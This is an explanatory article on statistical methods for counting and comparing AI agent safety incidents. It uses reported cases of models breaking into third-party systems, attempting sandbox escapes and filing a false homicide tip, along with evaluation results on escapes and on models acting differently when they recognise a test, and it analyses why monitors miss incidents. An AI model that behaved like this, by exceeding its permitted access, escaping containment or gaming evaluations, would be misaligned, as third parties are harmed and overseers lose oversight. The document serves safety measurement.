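Anthropic's system card has an example of this problem. An automated classifier searched training episodes for models using or looking for credentials they shouldn't have. In a fixed set of environments that the earliest models had also trained in, it flagged fewer than 0.01 percent of each model's episodes, and none of Mythos 5.1's. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43 percent of episodes. Comparing that figure with the older models' rates in the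 fixed set would make Mythos 5.1 look more than 40 times worse.

The fixed set gives a fairer comparison, but it leaves out the newer environments where the misuse apparently occurred. Standardization can't fill that gap because the older models have no measured rates in those environments. A developer would have to run an older model in them. For example, when Anthropic studied reasoning about graders, it collected new Opus 5 runs on tasks from Mythos 5.1's training and found similar rates in both models.

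### Testing whether two rates differ

Suppose version A has 4 incidents in 60,000 episodes and version B has 1 in 40,000, on comparable tasks. A's estimated rate is 2.7 times B's. An exact test can show whether chance could easily explain the difference.

The test takes the total of five incidents as given and asks how they would be divided if both versions had the same rate. Version A ran 60 percent of the episodes, so each incident would have a 60 percent chance of being A's. The chance that A would have at least four of the five is:

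P(4 or 5 of 5) = 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.337

This is the one-sided p-value. If the two versions were equally safe, a result at least this unfavorable to A would occur about a third of the time. We don't need to know how common incidents are to run the test, because the shared rate cancels when we divide the Poisson probability of the two counts by the probability of their total.

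Even if all five incidents had come from A, the p-value would have been 0.078. So with these episode counts, no split of five incidents could have shown that A was worse at the usual 5 percent level. With five times as much data and the same rates, there would be 20 incidents against 5, and the p-value would be 0.03.

We can also calculate an interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's. The Clopper-Pearson interval for A's share of the incidents, s, is 0.28 to 0.995. Converting each limit with s/(1 − s) × 40,000/60,000 gives a ratio between 0.26 and 131. If two models had one incident each in the same number of episodes, the interval for the ratio would be 1/78 to 78.

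To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new version has half the incident rate of the old one, a developer would need roughly 55 incidents across both versions. If the old version's rate is 1 in 47,002 episodes, collecting that many would take about 1.7 million episodes for each version.

Comparisons are easier when incidents are common and the evaluator publishes the number of runs for each model. In AISI's test, incidents affected nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fisher's exact test, which compares these shares, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.017. This probably overstates the evidence for a difference, because some of those runs influenced one another through the shared GitHub account.

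A high p-value doesn't show that two versions are equally safe. Anthropic trained two candidates for Mythos 5, but only one was trained in environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries. The other scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those environments was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. An interval for the difference would have shown how large a regression the evaluations could have missed.

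### Regression and partial pooling

With more than two versions or suites, it is convenient to put everything into one model. Poisson regression does this by modeling the logarithm of the expected count. For the invented table above:

log(expected incidents) = log(episodes) + β0 + β1 × newer + β2 × long

The variable "newer" is 1 for the newer version and 0 for the older, and "long" is 1 for long exercises and 0 for short ones. The term log(episodes), called the offset, has its coefficient fixed at 1, so doubling the episodes doubles the expected incidents. The ratio of the newer version's incident rate to the older's is e^β1, estimated at 0.5 with a rough 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.96.

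That interval is narrower than the one from standardization because the regression assumes that the ratio is the same in both suites, so the estimate depends mainly on the 50 incidents in the long exercises. If the newer version is better at long exercises and worse at short ones, the narrower interval is misleading. A developer can add a term that lets the ratio differ between suites, but estimating that term would again depend on the one incident in the short exercises.

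Poisson regression also assumes that incident counts vary only as much as a Poisson distribution allows, so clustered incidents require a negative binomial regression instead. If a version has no incidents, the standard estimate of its log rate goes to minus infinity, and the analyst needs a prior or an exact method. If the new version was run only with a new monitor and the old version only with the old one, no regression can separate the effect of the model version from that of the monitor.

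Partial pooling helps when some versions have very few incidents. It assumes that the versions' true rates are spread around a common average, and pulls each estimate towards that average, most strongly for versions with few episodes. If a gamma distribution with parameters a and b describes the spread, the estimate for a version with x incidents in N episodes is the posterior average given earlier, (a + x)/(b + N). For example, if a is 2 and b is 40,000, the common average is 1 incident in 20,000 episodes.

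| Incidents and episodes | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 60,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 16,667 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 26,667 |
| 0 in 5,000 | 0 | 1 in 22,500 |
| 3 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 1 in 9,000 |

The estimate of 1 in 22,500 is more believable than a rate of zero. But if the version in the last row really is much worse than the others, pooling will make it look only about twice as bad as average. Partial pooling is reasonable if, before seeing the data, the analyst had no reason to expect any particular version to be better or worse, so it is a poor choice for a version that the developer trained very differently.

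The analyst also has to decide how much to pool the rates. Setting a to 2 means that true rates typically differ from the average by about 70 percent. With dozens of versions, the data could help estimate that spread, but with three or four, the spread would be mostly an assumption.

### Giving every version the same test

A developer can avoid many of these problems by running each version on the same tasks in simulation, where incidents can be made common without harming anyone. After its incidents, Anthropic did this on a simulated internet. It built capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Another AI model, the auditor, set up each scenario and simulated the outside world's responses. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a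 person or breaking into a third party's system.

Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The text gives these figures as "out of 150 runs", without stating whether each model had 150. Each probably did, because if the three models had split 150 runs equally, each would have had 50 and every percentage would be an even number. With 150 runs each, the counts would be 123 for Mythos 5, 46 or 47 for Opus 5, and 49 or 50 for Mythos 5.1.

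The table assumes 150 runs for each of the eight models tested. Where a rounded rate fits two possible counts, the interval covers both. The last column is from a separate test, in which models were given ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | 95% exact interval | Attempted sandbox escape |
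|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 14 to 29% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 20 to 35% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 16 to 29% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 31 to 48% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 75 to 88% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 7 to 18% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 23 to 39% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 25 to 41% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag results clearly separate Mythos 5 from the others. The gap between it and Mythos 5.1 is 49 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 39 to 59. The runs may be less independent than this calculation assumes, for example if they reused a few scenarios, but clustering would have to multiply the variance by about 25 before the interval included zero. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are too close to rank.

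The results don't show steady improvement across versions. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did less harm in this test than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although the intervals overlap. The results strongly support Anthropic's conclusion that its newest models improve on Mythos 5, but they don't support the broader idea that newer models are safer.

The sandbox test ranks the models very differently. Mythos 5.1 goes from third worst to best, and Sonnet 4.6 becomes the worst. (Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.) The rank correlation between the two tests is exactly zero, so for these eight models, rank in one test doesn't help predict rank in the other. Anthropic didn't give the number of runs for the sandbox test. If it was again 150 per model, Mythos 5.1's result of 0 percent rules out only rates above about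 2 percent.

In a third simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked. Anthropic had trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its grading, and that variant attacked in 38 percent of runs. The error bar on that figure, roughly 26 to 52 percent, matches Wilson's formula for 19 attacks in 50 runs. If the eight models also had 50 runs each, their true attack rates could be as high as 6 percent, so the test can't rank them.

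A claim that one version is safer than another needs to name the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly explains that "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape in controlled tests. Mythos 5.1 had already scored 0 percent in September's test, so the improvement must be on a different test or over a different earlier model.

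### How far can we trust the simulated rankings?

Anthropic designed the capture-the-flag test to reproduce behavior from its own incidents and AISI's, and Mythos 5 was responsible for much of that behavior. A test based on one model's known failures tends to make that model look worse than the others. This may explain part of the 82 percent, especially since Mythos 5 was not the worst model in the sandbox test.

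A similar bias affects replays of real transcripts. Anthropic restarted nine models just before the harmful decisions in the July incidents and measured how often each declined to proceed. Mythos 5 did worst on its own transcript, declining about 23 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 did worst on its own, declining about 17 percent of the time. We should partly expect this, since Anthropic chose those moments because the original model had gone wrong there.

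The ranking of versions in the replays also depended heavily on the situation. Opus 5 declined every time on the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time on the Opus 4.7 transcript and almost never on the research model's transcript, where the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did best, declining about 85 percent of the time. A regression with a single effect for each version would fit these results badly.

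The auditor in the simulated tests also makes models harder to compare, because it adapts to each model while trying to provoke bad behavior. Two models therefore don't face quite the same test, and one may look worse because the auditor is better at provoking it. Anthropic warns that the exact ranking depends on how it built the auditor, and that the absolute rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is probably too large for the auditor alone to explain, but the auditor could explain smaller gaps.

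Models may also recognize that they are in a simulation. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, so the probability of harm was the probability that the model decided the situation was fake, multiplied by the probability that it did harm after deciding so. Anthropic found that both probabilities were lower for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5. Only the drop in the second is clearly an improvement in behavior. The situation was in fact fake, so a model could lower the first probability just by being worse at spotting simulations.

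Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better, but in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved its score in the opposite direction from telling it a false one. Two versions may therefore score differently because they infer different purposes for the test.

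The latest models seem more sensitive to being tested. Awareness of a test appeared to shape the model's choices in 32 percent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

The measured change between two versions can depend heavily on whether the models are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two versions cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent, a reduction of about 40 percent. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates were 53 percent and 7 percent, a reduction of 87 percent. The experiment was small and used a single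 environment, but it suggests a simple check. Developers could run both versions with and without such a line and report both comparisons.

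## How many incidents go undetected?

Comparing two models' incident rates also assumes that the search found the same share of each model's true incidents. That share is d in the equation from the first section, and it can't be determined from a count alone. Anthropic has searched its records several times since July 2026, and the differences between those searches provide some evidence of how large d is.

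### How Anthropic's count changed

| Published in 2026 | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 cybersecurity runs | 3 incidents |
| 9 September | A set of runs that the July search had missed | 1 more, from January |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same 4 |
| 9 October | Other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | None as severe, but an unstated number of lesser incidents |

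Anthropic describes the July search as "agentic", which normally means that an AI agent decides where to look. Anthropic chose this method because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. That set included the January incident.

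Anthropic described the missed set but didn't give its size, so we can't calculate a corrected rate. Four incidents would make the rate 1 in 35,500 if the set contained 1,000 runs, and 1 in 60,300 if it contained 100,000. If the set contained 47,002 runs, its one incident would match the July rate of 1 in 47,002 and leave the estimate unchanged. If it contained more, including it would lower the estimated rate despite the additional incident.

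Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others that were as severe.

### What the October report added

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of less serious behavior. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages.

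The false homicide tip mentioned in the first section belongs to the second category. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its first review, and Anthropic found it on 28 September.

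It isn't clear whether the run was among the 481 million transcripts. If it was, the September scan would still not have counted it, because it was looking for incidents as severe as the four break-ins. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that Anthropic looked for severe incidents first and only then for milder ones. The false tip is therefore not evidence that the scan was bad at finding break-ins, since a search can find every break-in without finding any false tips.

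The severity threshold also affects the count of break-ins. In one of the October cases, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's website, then found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic describes the four earlier incidents as unauthorized access to real third-party systems, and the university case seems to fit that description. A count of all cases of unauthorized access would be at least five.

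We can't calculate a rate from the October report because, as Rijo points out, it doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. (The "4" in his headline is the number of categories.) Even a single behavior can be hard to count. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. That could be 20 incidents or one, depending on how an incident is defined and how many runs were involved.

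More cases may turn up. In October, Anthropic was still scanning a larger pool of low-risk transcripts, along with its internal use of Claude and the training environments with internet access. The company may not have known how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in September that it had not answered his question about this.

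The list of OpenAI's incidents was also growing. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Bot Mutiny mentions break-ins at other websites, including some run by the Australian government. On 10 October, Willison quoted a statement from the Wikimedia Foundation, which had searched its own sites and found unauthorized activity by OpenAI's agents, including edits to its wikis.

### Where a search loses incidents

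An incident is counted only if someone searches its transcript, the search flags it and a reviewer agrees. The detection probability is therefore a product:

d = P(searched) × P(flagged | searched) × P(confirmed | flagged)

If the three probabilities are 95, 95 and 90 percent, d is 81 percent.

Before July, the first probability was probably low. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts, after the fact. It doesn't give the size of the sample. If it was 10 percent, an incident confined to one run had at most a 10 percent chance of being noticed. The Opus 4.7 incident took place in four runs, so the chance that at least one of them was in the sample would have been 34 percent. A list of known incidents will therefore tend to overrepresent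 those that involved several runs.

Reviewers can also miss incidents at the last step. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a transcript of a break-in.

The best evidence for the middle step comes from Anthropic's tests of its monitors on the July incidents. One offline monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions in one incident and about 50 percent in another. These figures are shares of actions, so they don't measure how often the monitor detects incidents. One percent of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run is about 19 flags, yet Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

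Reviewing every run with at least one flag would have caught the incident. But if the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it would also flag 85 percent of harmless runs of that length, which is too many for anyone to check. The monitor's sensitivity to incidents depends on how many flags trigger a review, so a developer that reports this sensitivity needs to measure it on whole runs.

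Few such measurements exist. Anthropic reports that the classifiers it uses to block hacking by customers would have stopped all three of the July incidents, and that a classifier in its coding product would have stopped two. With only three incidents, the first result supports a sensitivity of 37 percent or more, and the second is compatible with anything from 9 to 99 percent. Anthropic has also built new tools that blocked every case in the October report. This suggests the tools would catch repeats of those cases, but it is weak evidence that they would catch new ones, because Anthropic presumably built them with such behavior in mind.

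### What does finding four out of four show?

The September scan had four known incidents to find and found them all. To get a lower limit for its sensitivity, we look for the value at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

d^4 = 0.05, so d = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

With 95 percent confidence, the scan's sensitivity is at least 47 percent. If it is exactly 47 percent, four detected incidents imply about 8.5 in total, so the scan would have missed four or five.

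The number of incidents also varies by chance, which adds to the uncertainty. To keep the overall confidence at 95 percent or more, we allow a 2.5 percent chance of error in each limit. The exact upper limit for a count of four is then 10.24 expected detections, and the lower limit on sensitivity falls to 40 percent. Dividing 10.24 by 0.40 gives an upper limit of about 26 expected incidents in a repeat of everything the scan covered, compared with the four that Anthropic found.

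Even these limits are optimistic, because earlier searches had already found the four known incidents, so they were probably easier to find than a random sample of all incidents would be. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the scan. If Claude considers some type of break-in harmless when it reads the transcript, the scan could have missed every example of that type and still found all four known incidents.

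More known incidents would help with the first problem, their small number. Even if a search finds every known incident, it takes 29 of them to show a sensitivity of at least 90 percent, 59 to show 95 percent and 299 to show 99 percent. No developer has that many real break-ins to test with.

### Planting test incidents

An evaluator can estimate how many incidents a search misses by adding transcripts of artificial incidents to the real transcripts and counting how many of them the search finds. Harlan Mills proposed the same method for software in the 1970s. He suggested adding known bugs to a program and using the share that testers find to estimate how many real bugs they have missed.

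Suppose an evaluator plants 60 incidents and the search finds 54. The estimated sensitivity is 90 percent, with an exact interval from 80 to 96 percent. If the same search found four real incidents, the estimated total is 4/0.9, or about 4.4. If the September scan had found all 59 of 59 planted incidents, the upper limit of 26 expected incidents would fall to 11. Planting more incidents wouldn't reduce most of the remaining uncertainty, which would come from the small number of real incidents.

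The evaluator has to plant the incidents before the first stage of the search. If the September scan's operators had added planted incidents only to the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, they would have learned nothing about incidents among the other 472 million. The people who run the search also shouldn't know which transcripts are planted, or they may adjust the search until it finds them.

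Making planted incidents realistic is harder. Anthropic has many candidates from the simulated hacking exercises in which Mythos 5 did severe harm. But another AI model played the people in those exercises, and Anthropic notes that messages written this way can reveal the simulation. A reviewer might find these transcripts unusually easy to spot, or might correctly decide that nobody was harmed and not flag them.

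Real transcripts with the names, dates and tools changed would be more convincing, but 60 variations on four incidents aren't 60 independent tests. A search that finds one version of the Opus 4.7 incident will probably find the others, so the exact interval would be too narrow, just as it is for clustered episodes. A better test would use incidents that several people invented separately, including some unlike any seen so far.

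### Correcting for false alarms

A count can be too low because of missed incidents or too high because of false alarms. The rate of false alarms depends on specificity, the share of incident-free runs that the search leaves unflagged. Even with a specificity of 99.9 percent, a search of 141,006 runs would produce about 141 false flags. If the search also flagged all six runs known in July to contain incidents, only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

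The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, adjusts for both kinds of error. Let p be the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The share of episodes flagged, q, consists of true and false flags:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 147 flags in 141,006 runs, perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9 percent, the formula correctly gives six affected runs. With the same number of flags, it gives 20 if the specificity is 99.91 percent and minus eight if it is 99.89 percent. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 384,000 runs already known to be free of incidents, more than the whole campaign contains. Even if the specificity were known exactly, the number of false flags would typically vary by about 12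 from one campaign to the next, twice the number of incidents.

For rare incidents, having someone check every flag is much better. Reading 147 transcripts takes modest effort. If the checks are accurate, hardly any false alarms remain and the formula becomes p = q/Se, where q counts only confirmed incidents, which is the same as dividing by d. The work grows with the number of transcripts, though. A second-stage reviewer with a specificity of 99.9 percent would still produce 9,200 false flags among the 9.2 million transcripts in the September scan.

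The full correction is more useful for common behavior that nobody can check case by case. For example, Anthropic used a classifier to look for mild biased reasoning in training, such as a model recognizing a rule and then arguing its way around it. The classifier flagged 2.5 percent of episodes late in Mythos 5.1's training. The lowest rate across the five models and three training stages that Anthropic compared was 1.7 percent.

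The lowest flagged share, 1.7 percent, limits how common false alarms could have been. If the classifier's specificity was the same for all the models, it must have been at least about 98.3 percent, because a lower specificity would have flagged more than 1.7 percent of each model's runs through false alarms alone. If its sensitivity was 80 percent, the true rate for Mythos 5.1 would be 3.1 percent with no false alarms and 1.0 percent with a specificity of 98.3 percent. The flagged share of 2.5 percent could therefore be too high or too low, and small differences between models could reflect the classifier's errors more than the models' behavior.

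### Auditing the transcripts that nobody flagged

Checking flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not missed incidents, which are among the unflagged transcripts. The obvious way to look for them is to read a random sample of those transcripts.

The first stage of the September scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose that auditors read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and found no incidents. By the rule of three, the incident rate among the unflagged transcripts could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 141,000 missed incidents. To rule out even ten missed incidents, the auditors would have to read about 122 million of the unflagged transcripts, or 26 percent, without finding an incident.

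The first stage was probably good at catching this kind of incident, because an agent can hardly attack a company over the internet without leaving a web address or IP address in the record. The calculation shows only that a random audit of a practical size would add almost no support to this argument, not that Anthropic may have missed 141,000 break-ins.

A stratified audit is more efficient. The evaluator sorts the transcripts into groups by how likely they are to contain an incident, reads a larger share of the riskier groups, and weights the results to make up for the difference:

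estimated incidents = Σ (over groups) (transcripts in group / transcripts read) × incidents found

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The table shows an invented audit of 141,006 runs, which a classifier has sorted by how suspicious they look.

| Group | Runs | Runs read | Weight | Incidents found | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High suspicion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
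| Medium suspicion | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Low suspicion | 130,006 | 2,000 | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The auditors found six incidents, but the estimated total is ten. The one they found in the medium group counts as five because they read only a fifth of that group.

The low-suspicion group causes most of the uncertainty. Auditors found no incidents in the 2,000 runs they read from it, but the group could still contain up to about 195. Finding one incident would have raised the estimated total from 10 to 75. For a given amount of reading, the estimate is most precise when the share of each group that auditors read is proportional to the square root of that group's incident rate. If medium-suspicion runs are 100 times as likely to contain an incident as low-suspicion runs, auditors should read ten times as large a share of them.

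Excluding transcripts from the audit altogether is even better. If network records prove that some of the 472 million transcripts came from machines with no route to the internet, those transcripts are structural zeros, meaning they cannot contain this kind of incident, and nobody needs to audit them. A sample of the remaining transcripts will give a much lower limit on the number of undetected incidents.

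### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then making a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for incidents if two searches for them are done separately.

Suppose that the first search finds n1 incidents, the second finds n2, and m of them are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the share of the second list that the first search also found, m/n2, estimates the first search's sensitivity. Dividing n1 by that share gives the estimated total:

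N = n1 × n2 / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. For small numbers, statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version, which is less biased and still works if the lists have nothing in common:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its September scan found four, including those three. Both formulas estimate a total of four, so no incidents appear to be missing. The usual standard error for Chapman's formula is zero here, which would imply that the estimate has no uncertainty.

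That certainty is obviously false. If there were N incidents and the searches were independent, the chance that the September scan's four would include all three from July is:

(N − 3) / [N! / (4! (N − 4)!)]

This is 40 percent if there were five incidents in total, 7 percent if there were eight, and just under 5 percent if there were nine. The data would therefore be compatible with any total from four to eight.

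The two searches weren't independent, though. Anthropic ran both, already knew about the incidents when it designed the second, and relied on AI agents to do the reading. If both searches tend to find the same incidents, their overlap will make the estimated total too low.

This happens even when the searchers never communicate, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 incidents, 20 blatant and 20 subtle, and each search finds 90 percent of the blatant ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Each list will have 20 incidents on average, with 16.4 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 24 instead of 40. Applying it separately to blatant and subtle incidents would give the right total from these average counts. But only 0.2 subtle incidents are expected to appear on both lists, so the estimate for that group would be useless in practice.

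Severe incidents are probably easier to find than mild ones. They often involve more actions, which gives a monitor more chances to detect them. Developers also look for them first, as Anthropic did, and outsiders are more likely to complain about a stolen database than an odd form submission. The Mythos 5 incident was an exception, since it concerned Anthropic most but was the one its offline monitor would probably have missed. Still, it is reasonable to assume that a developer's list contains too few mild incidents, and to estimate sensitivity separately for each level of severity.

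Capture-recapture also requires both searches to cover the same episodes. In August, Anthropic searched the runs that its July search had missed, so the two searches could not have found the same incident. With no incidents in common, Lincoln-Petersen would divide by zero, and Chapman's formula would give a meaningless total of seven.

### Could outsiders supply the second list?

A list of incidents from outside Anthropic would be more independent than another search by the company. Suppose outsiders report five incidents, four of which Anthropic had already found. The estimated sensitivity of Anthropic's search is then 80 percent, with an exact interval from 28 to 99 percent. If Anthropic's own list has 20 incidents, the estimated total is 25.

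Victims rarely know that an AI agent has done something to them, as the July break-ins showed. The Philadelphia police had the false tip on file for more than two months. It was unsigned, so they had no sign that a language model wrote it, and Bot Mutiny reports that it was marked as spam and never passed on to investigators.

Some outsiders do notice incidents. Rijo reports that the operator of da.gd, one of the link shorteners Claude had used, contacted Anthropic. The Wikimedia Foundation found OpenAI's agents by searching for them. A site with good records that is popular with agents could produce a useful list, but only of incidents on that site. The list would miss incidents at small companies with poor logs, and if the developer's own search is also worse at finding those, the estimated total will again be too low.

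The evaluation company is another possible source. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs of one exercise, but tried to get into a real domain in "a handful of cases". A list compiled from Irregular's network logs would be a useful addition to a transcript search because the logs show where the machine connected, rather than what the agent wrote. Both lists would have to use the same definition of an incident, though, and Irregular's description includes attempts as well as successful break-ins.

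An independent research group could also search the same transcripts. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, as saying that Anthropic's disclosures showed the need for credible third-party verification. For capture-recapture, the group should work without seeing the developer's list and avoid using the developer's model as the reviewer, because that model would probably miss the same incidents. For its investigation of the Anthropic incidents, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, so it could find new incidents. But METR already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again would reveal little about the sensitivity of either search.

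### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Incidents can take months to find, so recent counts tend to be too low. The police tip took 72 days to find, the January incident took about seven months, and the earliest of the July incidents took about three months.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count new infections before all the test results are in. They estimate F(t), the share of cases that are reported within a time t, and divide recent counts by it. For incidents, the share found so far also depends on the eventual sensitivity, d:

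expected count so far = true incidents × d × F(time since they happened)

Suppose that half of the incidents that will ever be found are found within 90 days of occurring, half of the rest in the next 90 days, and so on. Only 21 percent of those that occurred 30 days ago would have been found by today. If a campaign ran steadily for 180 days and the developer counted incidents on the last day, it would have found about 46 percent of the eventual total. Three known incidents would then imply an eventual total of about 6.5. Six months later, the developer would have found about 86 percent.

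Estimating F from known delays is difficult because the longest delays haven't ended yet. In October 2026, an incident from July can have a recorded delay of at most three months. In the example above, the average delay is 130 days, but it is 70 days among incidents from 180 days ago that have been detected. Averaging known delays without correcting for this makes detection seem faster than it is.

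A smooth delay curve also fits Anthropic's history badly, because the delays for the July incidents depended mostly on when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. When discoveries come from occasional large searches, it makes more sense to record which episodes each search covered and estimate the search's sensitivity. A delay curve is better suited to continuous monitoring, where incidents turn up one at a time.

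In these cases, the delay between discovery and disclosure was much shorter than the delay before discovery. Anthropic published the July incidents six days after finding them. It published the police tip 11 days after finding it, having notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, or on 8 October, according to Anthropic. Of the 83 days between the tip and its publication, 72 had passed before Anthropic knew about it. Stan reports that US officials have since told AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents, but a rule like this can shorten only the 11 days after discovery.

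Real-time monitoring can shorten the remaining delay in detection. The monitors Anthropic now uses to halt escape attempts also alert a human, so an attempt that would once have gone unnoticed for months could appear in the records the same day. This is good for safety, but it will make counts of attempts hard to compare over time. If Anthropic records more attempts in late 2026 than in early 2026, its models may be trying to escape more often, or the company may be detecting more of their attempts.

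## Can rates too low to count be estimated?

The estimates so far start from incidents that somebody found, or from a long run of episodes without any. Neither is practical for very rare incidents, since showing that a rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million episodes without an incident. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer runs. Some measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate, while others deliberately make failures common and then correct the estimate to account for that.

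Nearly all the published tests concern a language model's reply to a single prompt, not an agent working for hours. The methods can give useful estimates when someone has already defined the failure and correctly described the environment, but they would not have shown Anthropic that its test machines were online.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model may answer the same dangerous question safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. For a prompt x and a behavior B:

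elicitation probability of x = P(the model's output shows B | x)

The incident rate per prompt is the average elicitation probability over all the prompts that users send. The method focuses on the highest probabilities, because a few prompts often account for most of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. The riskiest of n prompts should then have an elicitation probability near Q(n).

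To forecast Q(n) for more prompts than they tested, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line for the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S to 1/n then gives the forecast:

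ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

−ln Q(n) therefore shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so it would be 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19 for one prompt in 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million.

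| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

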